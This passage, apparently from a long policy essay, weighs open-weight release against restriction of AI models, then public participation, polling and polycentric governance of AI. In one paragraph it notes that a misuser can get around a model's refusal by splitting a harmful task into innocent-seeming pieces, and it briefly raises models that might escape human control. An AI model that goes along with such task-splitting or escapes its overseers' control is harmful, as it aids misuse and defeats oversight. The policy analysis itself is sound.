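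However, home computers have become useful for running models. According to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*, Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, or weights, and runs on a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. Meta made it by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An outsider who collects enough outputs through an interface can try the same, so the narrow service in Howard's argument may reveal more of the full model than he assumed.

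The best evidence for Howard's argument came from the attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against OpenAI's system, because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. A vetting scheme could have solved this problem only if Hugging Face had joined before the attack. Many organisations won't know they need such a model until somebody breaks in.

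### Resilience or non-proliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a fuller theory behind Howard's earlier preference for regulating use. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to suffer less harm when something goes wrong, whoever causes it. They contrast this with non-proliferation, which tries to limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example by export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models.

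Their argument rests on how misuse works. Suppose a thief uses AI for phishing, which means tricking people by email into giving up their passwords. He scans social media, picks his targets, drafts the messages and then uses the stolen passwords. A request for a persuasive email could come from him or from a marketing department, and the model has no way to distinguish the two. If it refuses, the marketers lose a legitimate use, and the thief can get around the refusal by splitting the job into innocent pieces. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Their proposal for biological weapons is likewise to tighten the screening of people who buy the materials.

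Advocates of wide access argue that non-proliferation creates dangers of its own. When many products rely on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that depends on keeping weights secret is poorly prepared if they leak. And if only a few companies hold the models, only their employees can do the safety research that requires deep access.

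Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open releases might make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever appeared. They cautiously recommend such releases and want governments to be ready to change policy. But a new policy would not affect models already published.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. But its author thinks the paper's policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing the defenders would be especially foolish if AI is not a normal technology. Better defences are therefore worth having on either view, but publishing ever more capable model weights is much harder to justify if AI might escape human control.

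In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan apply their theory to government restrictions. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They believe that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. To hold dangerous capabilities back for longer, a government would have to restrict open weights, then interfaces, and perhaps researchers' movements between countries. They recall the US government's failed attempt to control encryption software, in which it criminally investigated a programmer before courts and officials reversed the controls. They are less worried about voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

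They acknowledge that governments have invested little in resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrain a company alone. These obstacles also weaken their own position, since they reject non-proliferation partly because it is impractical. If a capability spreads within months and a hospital takes years to replace its computers, the hospital is in danger under both strategies. Resilience does have the advantage that its gains last. Once the hospital has secured its network, the protection remains after a model leaks, whereas restricting access may delay the danger by only a few months.

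### What a published model adds

The choice between these strategies depends partly on how much harm a published model makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this its marginal risk and propose six steps for assessing it. One of their examples is the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

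1. **Identify the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or state-backed teams use a model to search for flaws automatically.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already have automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it fails. They need only one usable flaw, while defenders must worry about all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and protect systems in layers so that one failure does not expose everything.
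4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In February 2024 the researchers knew of nobody who had successfully used an open model for such an attack. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably spot this misuse, since much searching for flaws is legitimate.
5. **Ask how easily defences can adapt.** Language models can make fuzzers more thorough, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
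6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them, and improved models will not greatly favour attackers.

An earlier assessment concluded that the marginal risk was low. That finding is too old to apply to current models, but the assessment's last step shows where to look for changes. For example, OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-6 Cyber, so the assumption that defenders have access is doubtful for those OpenAI has not vetted.

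The method counted against openness when applied to sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already fake such images with Photoshop, but somebody can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and share it with users who have no skill. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor note that Microsoft quickly fixed a closed system that people had used to make nude images of Taylor Swift. Nobody can do that for a model already on people's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor would still rather act against the websites that distribute the images, because image generators have become so cheap that policing them is impractical.

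Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had skipped or only partly completed some of the framework's steps. Those studies therefore had not demonstrated a marginal risk, though this does not show that the risk was small. The framework also provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

Another difficulty is that the baseline moves, because each published model becomes one of the existing tools with which an assessor compares the next one. Ten releases could together add a great deal even if each added very little. An assessor could guard against this by also comparing each new model with the tools available at a fixed earlier date.

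### Who defends wide access in 2026

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, the same day as Zuckerberg's essay. In it, he returns to the earlier argument for a "balance of power" with a thought experiment. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now.

The example assumes that equal access to a model gives people equal power. But Meta plans to auction extra computing power to customers who want more than the free service, so a rich litigant's lawyer could spend far longer on the case. Zuckerberg relies on this kind of inequality when he discusses crime, since he expects the authorities to outmatch criminals by running the same models with more computing power.

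Most of the essay is about access to a service, the personal AI agents that Meta would offer to billions of people, free or cheaply. Meta would also publish "some" open models. In Howard's terms, an agent that Meta controls is still a narrow interface, however many people use it. But Zuckerberg shares Howard's main fear, and says the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to keep powerful models for themselves. He proposes giving the government unfinished versions of new models, so that officials can repair critical systems without delaying the public release. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model met them, although Zuckerberg acknowledges that he still controls the company.

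Anthony Aguirre opposes building such systems at all, so wider distribution would not satisfy him. In Fortune (2026), he calls Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asks governments for a pause.

Meta has plenty to gain from the policies it recommends. Zuckerberg asks for fewer limits on training data, legal room for distillation, faster construction of data centres and no delays to releases. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes the future he wants as "primarily good for Meta". Meta's support for openness has also varied with how well its models were doing. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that Meta changed strategy after its open Llama 4 model was poorly received in 2025. In August 2026 the company was promising to publish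 the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model.

The Chinese developers have commercial reasons too, since open-weight models attract businesses that worry about their AI bills. These motives don't make the argument for wide access wrong, but they suggest that a company's current support for it can't be relied on to last. Companies that sell closed models have a commercial interest as well, since they would profit if governments restricted their cheaper rivals. Kapoor and Narayanan have less at stake commercially, although Kapoor is a fellow at Mozilla, which has long championed open-source software.

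The Trump administration told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two unnamed sources cited by The Straits Times.

### A public option

A government could make wide access less dependent on company strategy by building models itself. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed this for the United States in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023). Under their proposal, a federal programme would develop models that anyone could build on, with public input and political oversight. The government would not need to make the chips or own the data centres.

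Schneier and Sanders consider two cheaper substitutes for a public model inadequate. If the government bought or licensed a company's model, the public would know little about how the company had trained it. If the government relied on a nonprofit developer, that developer could change its purpose without asking anyone, as Schneier and Sanders think OpenAI did. They accept that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, but think broad access justifies these drawbacks.

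Building advanced models has become more expensive since they wrote. They put the cost of a single training run at more than $100 million and mentioned a task force's proposal that the US government spend $2.6 billion on computing and data for researchers. Business Standard reports that Meta alone may spend $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than fifty times the proposed sum. A public model on a modest budget could still be useful to schools and small firms, but it would leave control of the most powerful models with those Howard worries about. Public ownership does not ensure wide access, because a government that builds a model can keep it to itself. The programme would need a legal duty to serve the public.

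Wide access would also have to include more than a downloadable model. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), points out that people may be unable to use an openly licensed model if they lack the data, computers or expertise to run it. A rural clinic with no suitable computer, for example, would need someone to pay for one before it could benefit from Howard's "full power of AI". An international standard already certifies open software and data that serve development, but no AI system had gained recognition under it by the time of the report. The report recommends public investment in computing access and in training data for local languages.

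### Whether openness has substitutes

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) agrees that openness has served software and most AI well so far. But it argues that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers can get many of the same benefits in other ways.

They doubt that openness will help fix AI models as it has helped fix open-source software. Volunteers who find a bug in a program can often write a patch. Flaws in a model take longer to study and seldom have a simple repair. Even when a fixed version is released, people who have downloaded the old one need not switch, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has a reason to keep it.

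Seger and colleagues consider three benefits of openness: outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI. They also describe other ways to pursue these benefits, though they acknowledge that these methods have shortcomings. Structured access could let researchers and auditors examine models more deeply than ordinary customers can. Developers could organise secure collaborations and release models in stages. Democratic oversight of the companies could give the public influence without giving everyone a copy of the weights.

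These substitutes work better for some benefits than for others. On scrutiny, Kapoor and colleagues observe that some research requires the weights, that a developer's safety filters can make other studies impossible, and that nobody can repeat an experiment on a model once the company has retired it. Structured access could solve these problems if developers kept old models available and let researchers study the weights on secure machines. But developers decide whether to do so. OpenAI's assessors, for instance, got less access than Altman had promised them.

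Some useful applications depend on running a model locally. For example, a hospital that is not allowed to send patients' records to an outside company can run an open model on its own computers. The developer of a closed model could also install it there, but would give up some of the control that structured access is meant to preserve.

Wider control is the hardest benefit to replace. A user who depends on an interface needs continuing permission from the company that runs it. By Shevlane's reasoning, democratic oversight might give that user more influence over other people's use of AI than downloading a model would. But somebody has to set up that oversight, and the companies have to obey it. If a government restricts the weights before it sets up oversight, people lose one check on the companies before they get the other. It would be fairer for the law that restricts publication to also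 give researchers access and the public a role in decisions.

This answer to Seger and colleagues is weakest for a model that would clearly help a small group kill many people. Being able to repeat experiments and keep medical records private is valuable, but it would not justify permanently giving everyone such a model, even if the promised substitutes never arrived.

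## The case for broad participation in making the rules

Advocates of restriction and of open weights disagree mainly about results, such as whether a policy will prevent attacks or spread power. People who want the public to help make the rules can take either side of that dispute. They argue that those who bear a risk should have a say in it, that decisions need public consent to last, and that a broad group notices harms that experts miss. Any one of these arguments can fail while the others hold, and they support different amounts of participation.

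### A say for those who bear the risk

Many democratic theorists think that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some part in making it. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that a democracy cannot choose its voters by a vote, because it would first have to know who may take part. It also cannot identify beforehand everyone the decision will affect, because that depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who votes. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

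Giving people in other countries a say in the rules is easier to justify for a frontier model than for a town's parking, because someone can download weights published in California and use them the same day to attack a hospital in Kenya.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) argued that being affected by a decision does not by itself entitle someone to a say in it. If four men propose marriage to one woman, her choice affects all of them deeply, but none of them should have a vote on it. But the suitors had no right to marry her, whereas patients do have a right that nobody shuts down their hospital. Nozick's example is consistent with a narrower principle, that people should have a say when others expose them to a serious risk of being wronged. This principle covers the release of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but it hardly covers a chatbot's tone, which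 a customer can avoid by using another chatbot.

The narrower principle can also count against restriction. Someone who would merely like to use a withheld model has no more claim to be heard than a disappointed suitor. But if she needs the model to protect her network from attackers who have a similar one, withholding it puts her at risk too, which gives her a claim to be heard.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, two advocates of AI regulation, made a practical request along these lines in 2023, when they asked the US Senate's leader, Chuck Schumer, to include people directly affected by badly designed AI systems, as they recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Being heard gives people much less power than a vote, and the principle doesn't settle which they are owed. It can't plausibly give each person a veto, because a single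 objection could then stop a power station from being built.

### Whether decisions last without consent

The argument about consent is a prediction that can be tested. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts treated people fairly were more likely to see their authority as legitimate, and those who saw it as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. Tyler studied individuals and everyday laws, such as those on parking and shoplifting, so his findings are only indirect evidence of how companies would respond to rules on AI.

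On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and the industry lost all but one, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas once predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". He later said it would stop issuing permits for data centres, but still lost his office, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Many other issues influenced that race, and the effect of the local votes on projects already under way is unclear. But the local votes do show that official approval did not guarantee lasting public acceptance.

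Some institutions last without public consent to each decision. Most democracies, for example, leave interest rates to a central bank, and few people have a say in them. The public can consent to an institution and the limits on its power, and leave the daily decisions to its staff. An AI regulator might work the same way.

The argument that decisions need broad support to last applies to restrictions on access, since the next government can lift them. It is harder to apply to publishing a model's weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so the decision lasts whether or not anyone consents to it. The reason for asking people before publication then has to be the risk they will bear.

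### Harms that experts miss

In *Democratic Reason* (2012), Hélène Landemore argues that many ordinary judges can do better than a few expert ones. She draws partly on a theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters face a question with one right and one wrong answer, that each has the same probability *p* of getting it right, and that they make their mistakes independently. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more reliable than a single voter and becomes more so as the group grows. With *p* at 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9 per cent. But if *p* is below one half, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. With *p* at 0.45, those figures fall to 16 per cent and less than 0.1 per cent.

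Noticing a harm is different from voting on one, because a single person who sees it may be enough. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of spotting a particular problem, ten people have about a 10 per cent chance between them, and 300 people have about 95 per cent. This is the same arithmetic that makes a million holders of a dangerous model more worrying than 40. It assumes that people don't share blind spots, which is doubtful for ten engineers from the same company. Adding people with different lives should therefore help more than adding engineers. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, point out that the leading models learn mostly from English-language and Western text, so people from elsewhere may be the first to notice what a model leaves out. (Landemore also relies on a disputed theorem about diverse groups of problem-solvers.)

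A larger group also raises more false alarms, which somebody has to check. It may also overlook the people best placed to report a problem. In a chapter summarised by Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharoff warns that public debate favours people who already know the right vocabulary and forms of argument.

Schumer's nine private "AI Insight Forums" in 2023 offer some evidence that closed discussions miss problems. Technology executives had extraordinary access to senators at the forums. According to Hickok and Rotenberg, the resulting report mentioned data centres once. By August 2026, Americans who explained in a survey why they objected to data centres were citing water shortages, noise and rising electricity bills. But the building boom had barely begun in 2023, and public hearings might have missed the problem too.

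The case for many observers is stronger for harms that people already experience than for the hidden capabilities that most worry advocates of restriction. Neighbours will notice a data centre's noisy cooling system before a safety researcher does, but finding out whether a model can help with nerve agents takes deliberate testing.

### How much power participation gives

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in US housing programmes, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. She ranked eight practices by how much power they gave the people a programme was meant to serve. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people while trying to win them over or correct their attitudes. On the next three, officials tell people about a decision (informing), ask for their views (consultation), or give a few of them seats on a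 committee where officials can outvote them (placation). Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, where they negotiate with officials (partnership), hold a majority or a veto (delegated power), or run the programme (citizen control).

| What the public does | Arnstein's term | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learns about a decision | Informing | Anthropic publishes the constitution that its own team wrote for Claude (2026) |
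| Gives views that others may ignore | Consultation | Anthropic collects principles for a model from members of the public (2023) |
| Shares the decision | Partnership or delegated power | Local rules under which a data centre needs voters' approval before construction (2026) |
| Makes the decision | Citizen control | Binding local votes to ban data centres (2026) |

Anthropic used the principles it collected, but it could have ignored them and had no obligation to ask again. OpenAI's August 2025 exercise gave participants the same level of power. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, changed some of its published rules in response and decided for itself which suggestions to decline.

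In these examples, the public has much more power over data centres than over the models inside them. One reason is that American towns already had planning rules and ballots when the data centres arrived, while no comparable institution existed for the release of a model.

Arnstein admitted that her ladder was a simplification, since neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc. A higher rung is also not always fairer. If a town bans a data centre, the developer may build it in a neighbouring town whose residents had no vote, and analysts quoted by Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states. By Goodin's standard, giving full control to a group that excludes some of the people at risk could be worse than consulting all of them.

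### What people say about slowing AI

Polls are a weak form of consultation, but they give some idea of what people would do with more power. In a spring 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent of US adults preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, to developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 US adults, and 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI before proving it safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

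Several more polls appeared in September and October 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the most careful one, by the AP-NORC Center, which recruits its panel by random sampling. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covers a poll for a new organisation led by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state law on AI safety. A third poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), used web panels. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) covers a poll on proposed legislation.

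| Survey | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%; right pace about 25%; too slowly 8% |
| Bores's organisation, in Gold | 1,502 registered US voters, September | Is AI moving too fast? | Half said yes |
| *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely US voters, 15–16 September | Which do you prioritise most, safety or innovation? | Safety 76%; innovation 12%; not sure 11% |
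| Common Dreams | US voters, published 10 September | Do you back a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% did |

*Trump and AI* allowed people only one answer, so someone who valued both innovation and safety could still have chosen "safety". The 12 per cent who chose innovation are therefore not a measure of how many people value it. AP-NORC let people call several goals important, and found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to promoting innovation, as well as to human control and to protecting workers.

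The question about the bill has a different problem because it combines two policies, so a person who wanted to ban superintelligence but keep developing other advanced AI would have had to accept or reject both. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a survey in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This result doesn't show whether they would also oppose a government or an international laboratory building it.

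Bores's poll also found that voters of both parties wanted the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. Few people would choose the billionaires, so a comparison with scientists, courts or elected officials would better test how much power people want for themselves.

*Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, has the closest finding on who should have access. In closely contested House districts, 69 per cent of respondents gave priority to keeping AI out of the hands of enemies. This doesn't show whether they think a small security firm, a foreign student or the general public should be able to download a model, because people could agree with that priority and still support almost any policy described so far.

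The polls also give little support for letting officials control access. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and that they wanted new regulations. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Many Americans seem to want the government to restrain the industry but doubt that their politicians can do it.

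### Data centres and the 2026 exit polls

In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, 23 per cent of voters said that data centres, or possibly AI and data centres together, were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Reports differ on what the question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centres, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it was about AI and data centres, and treats the result as an apparent mandate for AI policy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. NBC and CBS have pooled their exit polling in past elections, so this may be the same survey rather than independent confirmation.

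The Republican polling firm Cygnal got a very different figure after the election. Only 1 per cent of its respondents said AI drove their vote, which put it last, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The two results are compatible, because an exit poll where voters rate each issue separately lets them call several issues major, while Cygnal counted only those who put AI first. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, so voters may have firm opinions on AI even if they care little about it.

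Opposition to data centres is also poor evidence of opposition to AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 65 per cent of 1,000 American adults surveyed in August 2026 opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their answers, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs, while 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. People answer such questions with what comes to mind first, so more of them may have shared that distrust, and CBS News found that opinions of data centres and of AI were connected. In a separate AP-NORC poll, 53 per cent were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier, as Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and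 Democrats are unified before the midterms*.

The ballot results are good evidence that people want control over what companies build near them, but almost no evidence about who should have access to frontier models. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its water use may use ChatGPT every day and not want to limit anyone's access.

### Ignorance, secrets and lobbyists

Most voters know little about how AI works, and Condorcet's arithmetic shows how badly a misinformed majority can do. Robert Dahl answered a similar objection in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He argued that decisions about such weapons require moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that physicists and generals have no special skill in deciding which risks are worth taking. Likewise, specialists can estimate how much an AI model would help someone make a pathogen, but they have no special authority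 on how much medical progress to give up to prevent that.

In practice the two kinds of question are hard to separate. When specialists disagree about the danger, as they do about open weights, the public has to decide whom to believe before it can weigh anything. Lund and Teel propose preparing people for this by teaching them to question AI systems and take part in governing them. They examined four AI literacy frameworks, including those of UNESCO and the US Department of Labor, and found that all four mainly train people to use AI carefully. They report no trial of their alternative, so it is not yet known whether such teaching improves people's judgement about policy.

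Secrecy is harder to overcome, because a full account of why a model is dangerous may help an attacker. Dennis Thompson's essay "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) offers a useful test: a government may keep some facts secret if the public has openly debated and accepted the rule that permits it. Voters can decide whether hospitals should get a hacking model before everybody else without seeing a working exploit. Hickok and Rotenberg mention the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which held public hearings even though it dealt with national security. But the commission was investigating something everybody knew had happened. The public may have to trust that an unreleased model is dangerous, unless independent people with access to it can confirm the danger.

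Open processes may also favour organised groups. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965): a few firms with a lot to gain will pay to influence a decision, while millions of people with a little to lose each will leave it to others. Rival AI political committees had spent $2.55 million on the 2026 Democratic primary for one New York congressional seat when Transformer published *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. The committees also shared starkly different polls of the race. Bores, the candidate supported by the side favouring stronger safeguards, lost.

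However, well-funded groups did not reliably win once the whole electorate took part. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) finds that those opposed to regulation struggled to turn their spending into victories in November. Closed decisions are hardly safer from influence. Lau and colleagues write that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Olson's point therefore applies at least as well to private meetings, where a lobbyist has fewer people to persuade and no opponents in the room.

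Advocates of AI regulation also organise. One group presented a Hart Research poll at a meeting about the 2028 election, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*. Of the 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters polled in six states, 83 per cent wanted their next presidential candidate to refuse money from AI companies. The poll left out Republicans, so it indicates what Democratic candidates will hear from voters rather than what the country thinks.

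### One country's public and everyone else

Nearly all these polls and votes are American. If Americans voted to publish every model, people in Kenya would bear part of the risk, and if Americans voted to stop frontier development, people elsewhere would lose some of the benefits. The argument for giving the American public a say is therefore also an argument against letting it decide alone. Goodin considered alternatives to a worldwide vote, such as limiting what a country may do to outsiders or making it compensate those it harms. In the case of AI, a country might bar its companies from publishing certain weights, or might allow publication and pay for other countries' defences.

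Most states have had little part even in discussing such terms. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven major international AI governance initiatives it examined. The UN General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. It scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

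All 193 member states may take part in the Dialogue, whether or not they have a frontier developer, and companies, researchers and civil society groups can contribute. This is a gain for countries that the earlier initiatives left out. But the Dialogue is a forum for sharing experience and discussing cooperation. It cannot block a release or order a company to grant access, and its mandate excludes military AI. It counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, with governments in the place of citizens.

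The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has shown no wish to move the governance of AI to the international level. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A country without an AI developer can still decide which services to admit and how to protect its hospitals, but it has to persuade Washington or Beijing if it wants a say in what American or Chinese companies release.

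## The case for proposing and comparing many governance designs

If Washington or Beijing makes the rules for everybody, everybody also lives with its mistakes. This is a reason to distrust any plan that puts one set of rules in charge of advanced AI from the start. The argument for trying several sets goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows which rules would prevent serious harm at an acceptable cost.
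2. Early choices are hard to undo, because nobody can recall published weights, and companies and agencies build their routines around the first law they get.
3. Different designs go wrong in different ways, so a mistake in one need not cause the same harm everywhere.
4. Governments should therefore invite many proposals, let critics attack them openly, try several and keep the means to change course.

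Someone who accepts the case for comparing many governance designs can still prefer restriction or open weights, but the argument counts against forms of either that prevent comparison. Once a dangerous model is published, designs that depend on withholding it can no longer be tested. A single international laboratory such as MAGIC would leave no other laboratory to compare it with.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. Trying several designs is meant to ease this dilemma by letting governments act and gather evidence at the same time.

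### Many centres of authority

In polycentric governance, several independent centres of authority make rules and can observe and learn from one another. The political economists Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word "polycentric" in 1961 for American metropolitan areas where many local governments made decisions independently. Reformers thought this arrangement was wasteful and wanted to merge the governments, but the three replied that it might work well.

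In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared neighbourhoods around Indianapolis that had small police departments with similar neighbourhoods that relied on the city's large one. The small departments generally served residents as well or better. Later work found that large organisations were better at some tasks, such as running crime laboratories. The best scale therefore depended on the task, and the same is probably true of governing AI. Few places could assemble the experts and classified information needed to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, but many could write their own rules for chatbots in schools.

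Elinor Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations without exhausting them. The lasting arrangements had clear boundaries, reliable monitoring and penalties that grew with repeated offences. Monitoring is harder for AI than for a village fishery, because no state can see everyone who has downloaded a model. AI governance is also vulnerable to the failures of polycentric systems that Ostrom listed in a 2009 paper on climate change, including polluters who move to places without rules, inadequate certification, and participants who game the system or leave the effort to others.

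### Whether varied groups find better answers

Ostrom's work suggests where people could try out different rules. A theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 offers a reason to involve different kinds of people in designing those rules. In the theorem, agents search for the best of many possible solutions. Each agent has its own method and stops when that method finds nothing better. In a group, one agent starts where another stopped, and the group finishes when no agent can improve the result.

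The theorem needs several conditions:

- All the agents agree on how good each solution is.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the search stops short of the best solution, some agent in the population can improve on it.
- The population is large, and so are the groups drawn from it.

Under these conditions, a group picked at random will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the individually best agents. This is because a very large population contains many copies of the best agent. The top performers therefore all get stuck in the same places, while a large random group includes somebody who can get past each sticking point.

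Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which they placed 2,000 solutions around a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three different step lengths, from 1 to 12, which it tried in a fixed order. An agent with steps of 2, 5 and 11 would look two places ahead, move there if the value was higher, then look five places ahead, and so on until no step helped. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such agents. Groups of the ten best agents reached an average value of 92.6, and random groups of ten reached 94.5. With groups of twenty, the averages were 93.8 and 94.7, so the random groups' advantage was smaller.

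The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the result in 2014. She found that the theorem as stated was false unless every solution had a different value. She argued that the repaired theorem had almost no content, because it compared copies of an agent that sometimes fails with a group that by assumption never gets stuck. She also thought that randomness, rather than diversity, explained the simulation's results.

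The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that random selection helped because it tended to produce a varied group. The charge of triviality is also weaker than it sounds, since every theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions. The theorem's relevance depends on whether real problems satisfy those assumptions. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues raised a more serious objection the same year. Because the simulation assigned values at random, an agent that did well on one problem had no particular skill at the next. When they made the problems smoother, so that nearby solutions had similar values, skill carried over and groups of the best agents could outperform randomly selected ones.

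AI governance most obviously fails the first condition. Jeremy Howard and Anthony Aguirre would disagree about how good a world of freely available models was even if they agreed on every fact about it. People also can't evaluate a law as quickly as a simulated agent checks a number. The theorem gives some support for mixing engineers, lawyers and police officers in a group that has to stop thieves from stealing model weights, because the group's members share a goal, but it can't be used to decide how much openness a government should give up for security.

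### State laws as experiments

American states already offer a limited test of different designs. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, examines the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three laws focus on published safety plans and incident reports. The report argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

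The laws differ in details that officials could compare. New York requires more detailed plans than California and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models. California's limit falls to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to KPMG. Illinois built on both laws and added an independent auditor who checks whether a developer follows its own policies, as Fortune (2026) reports. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*.

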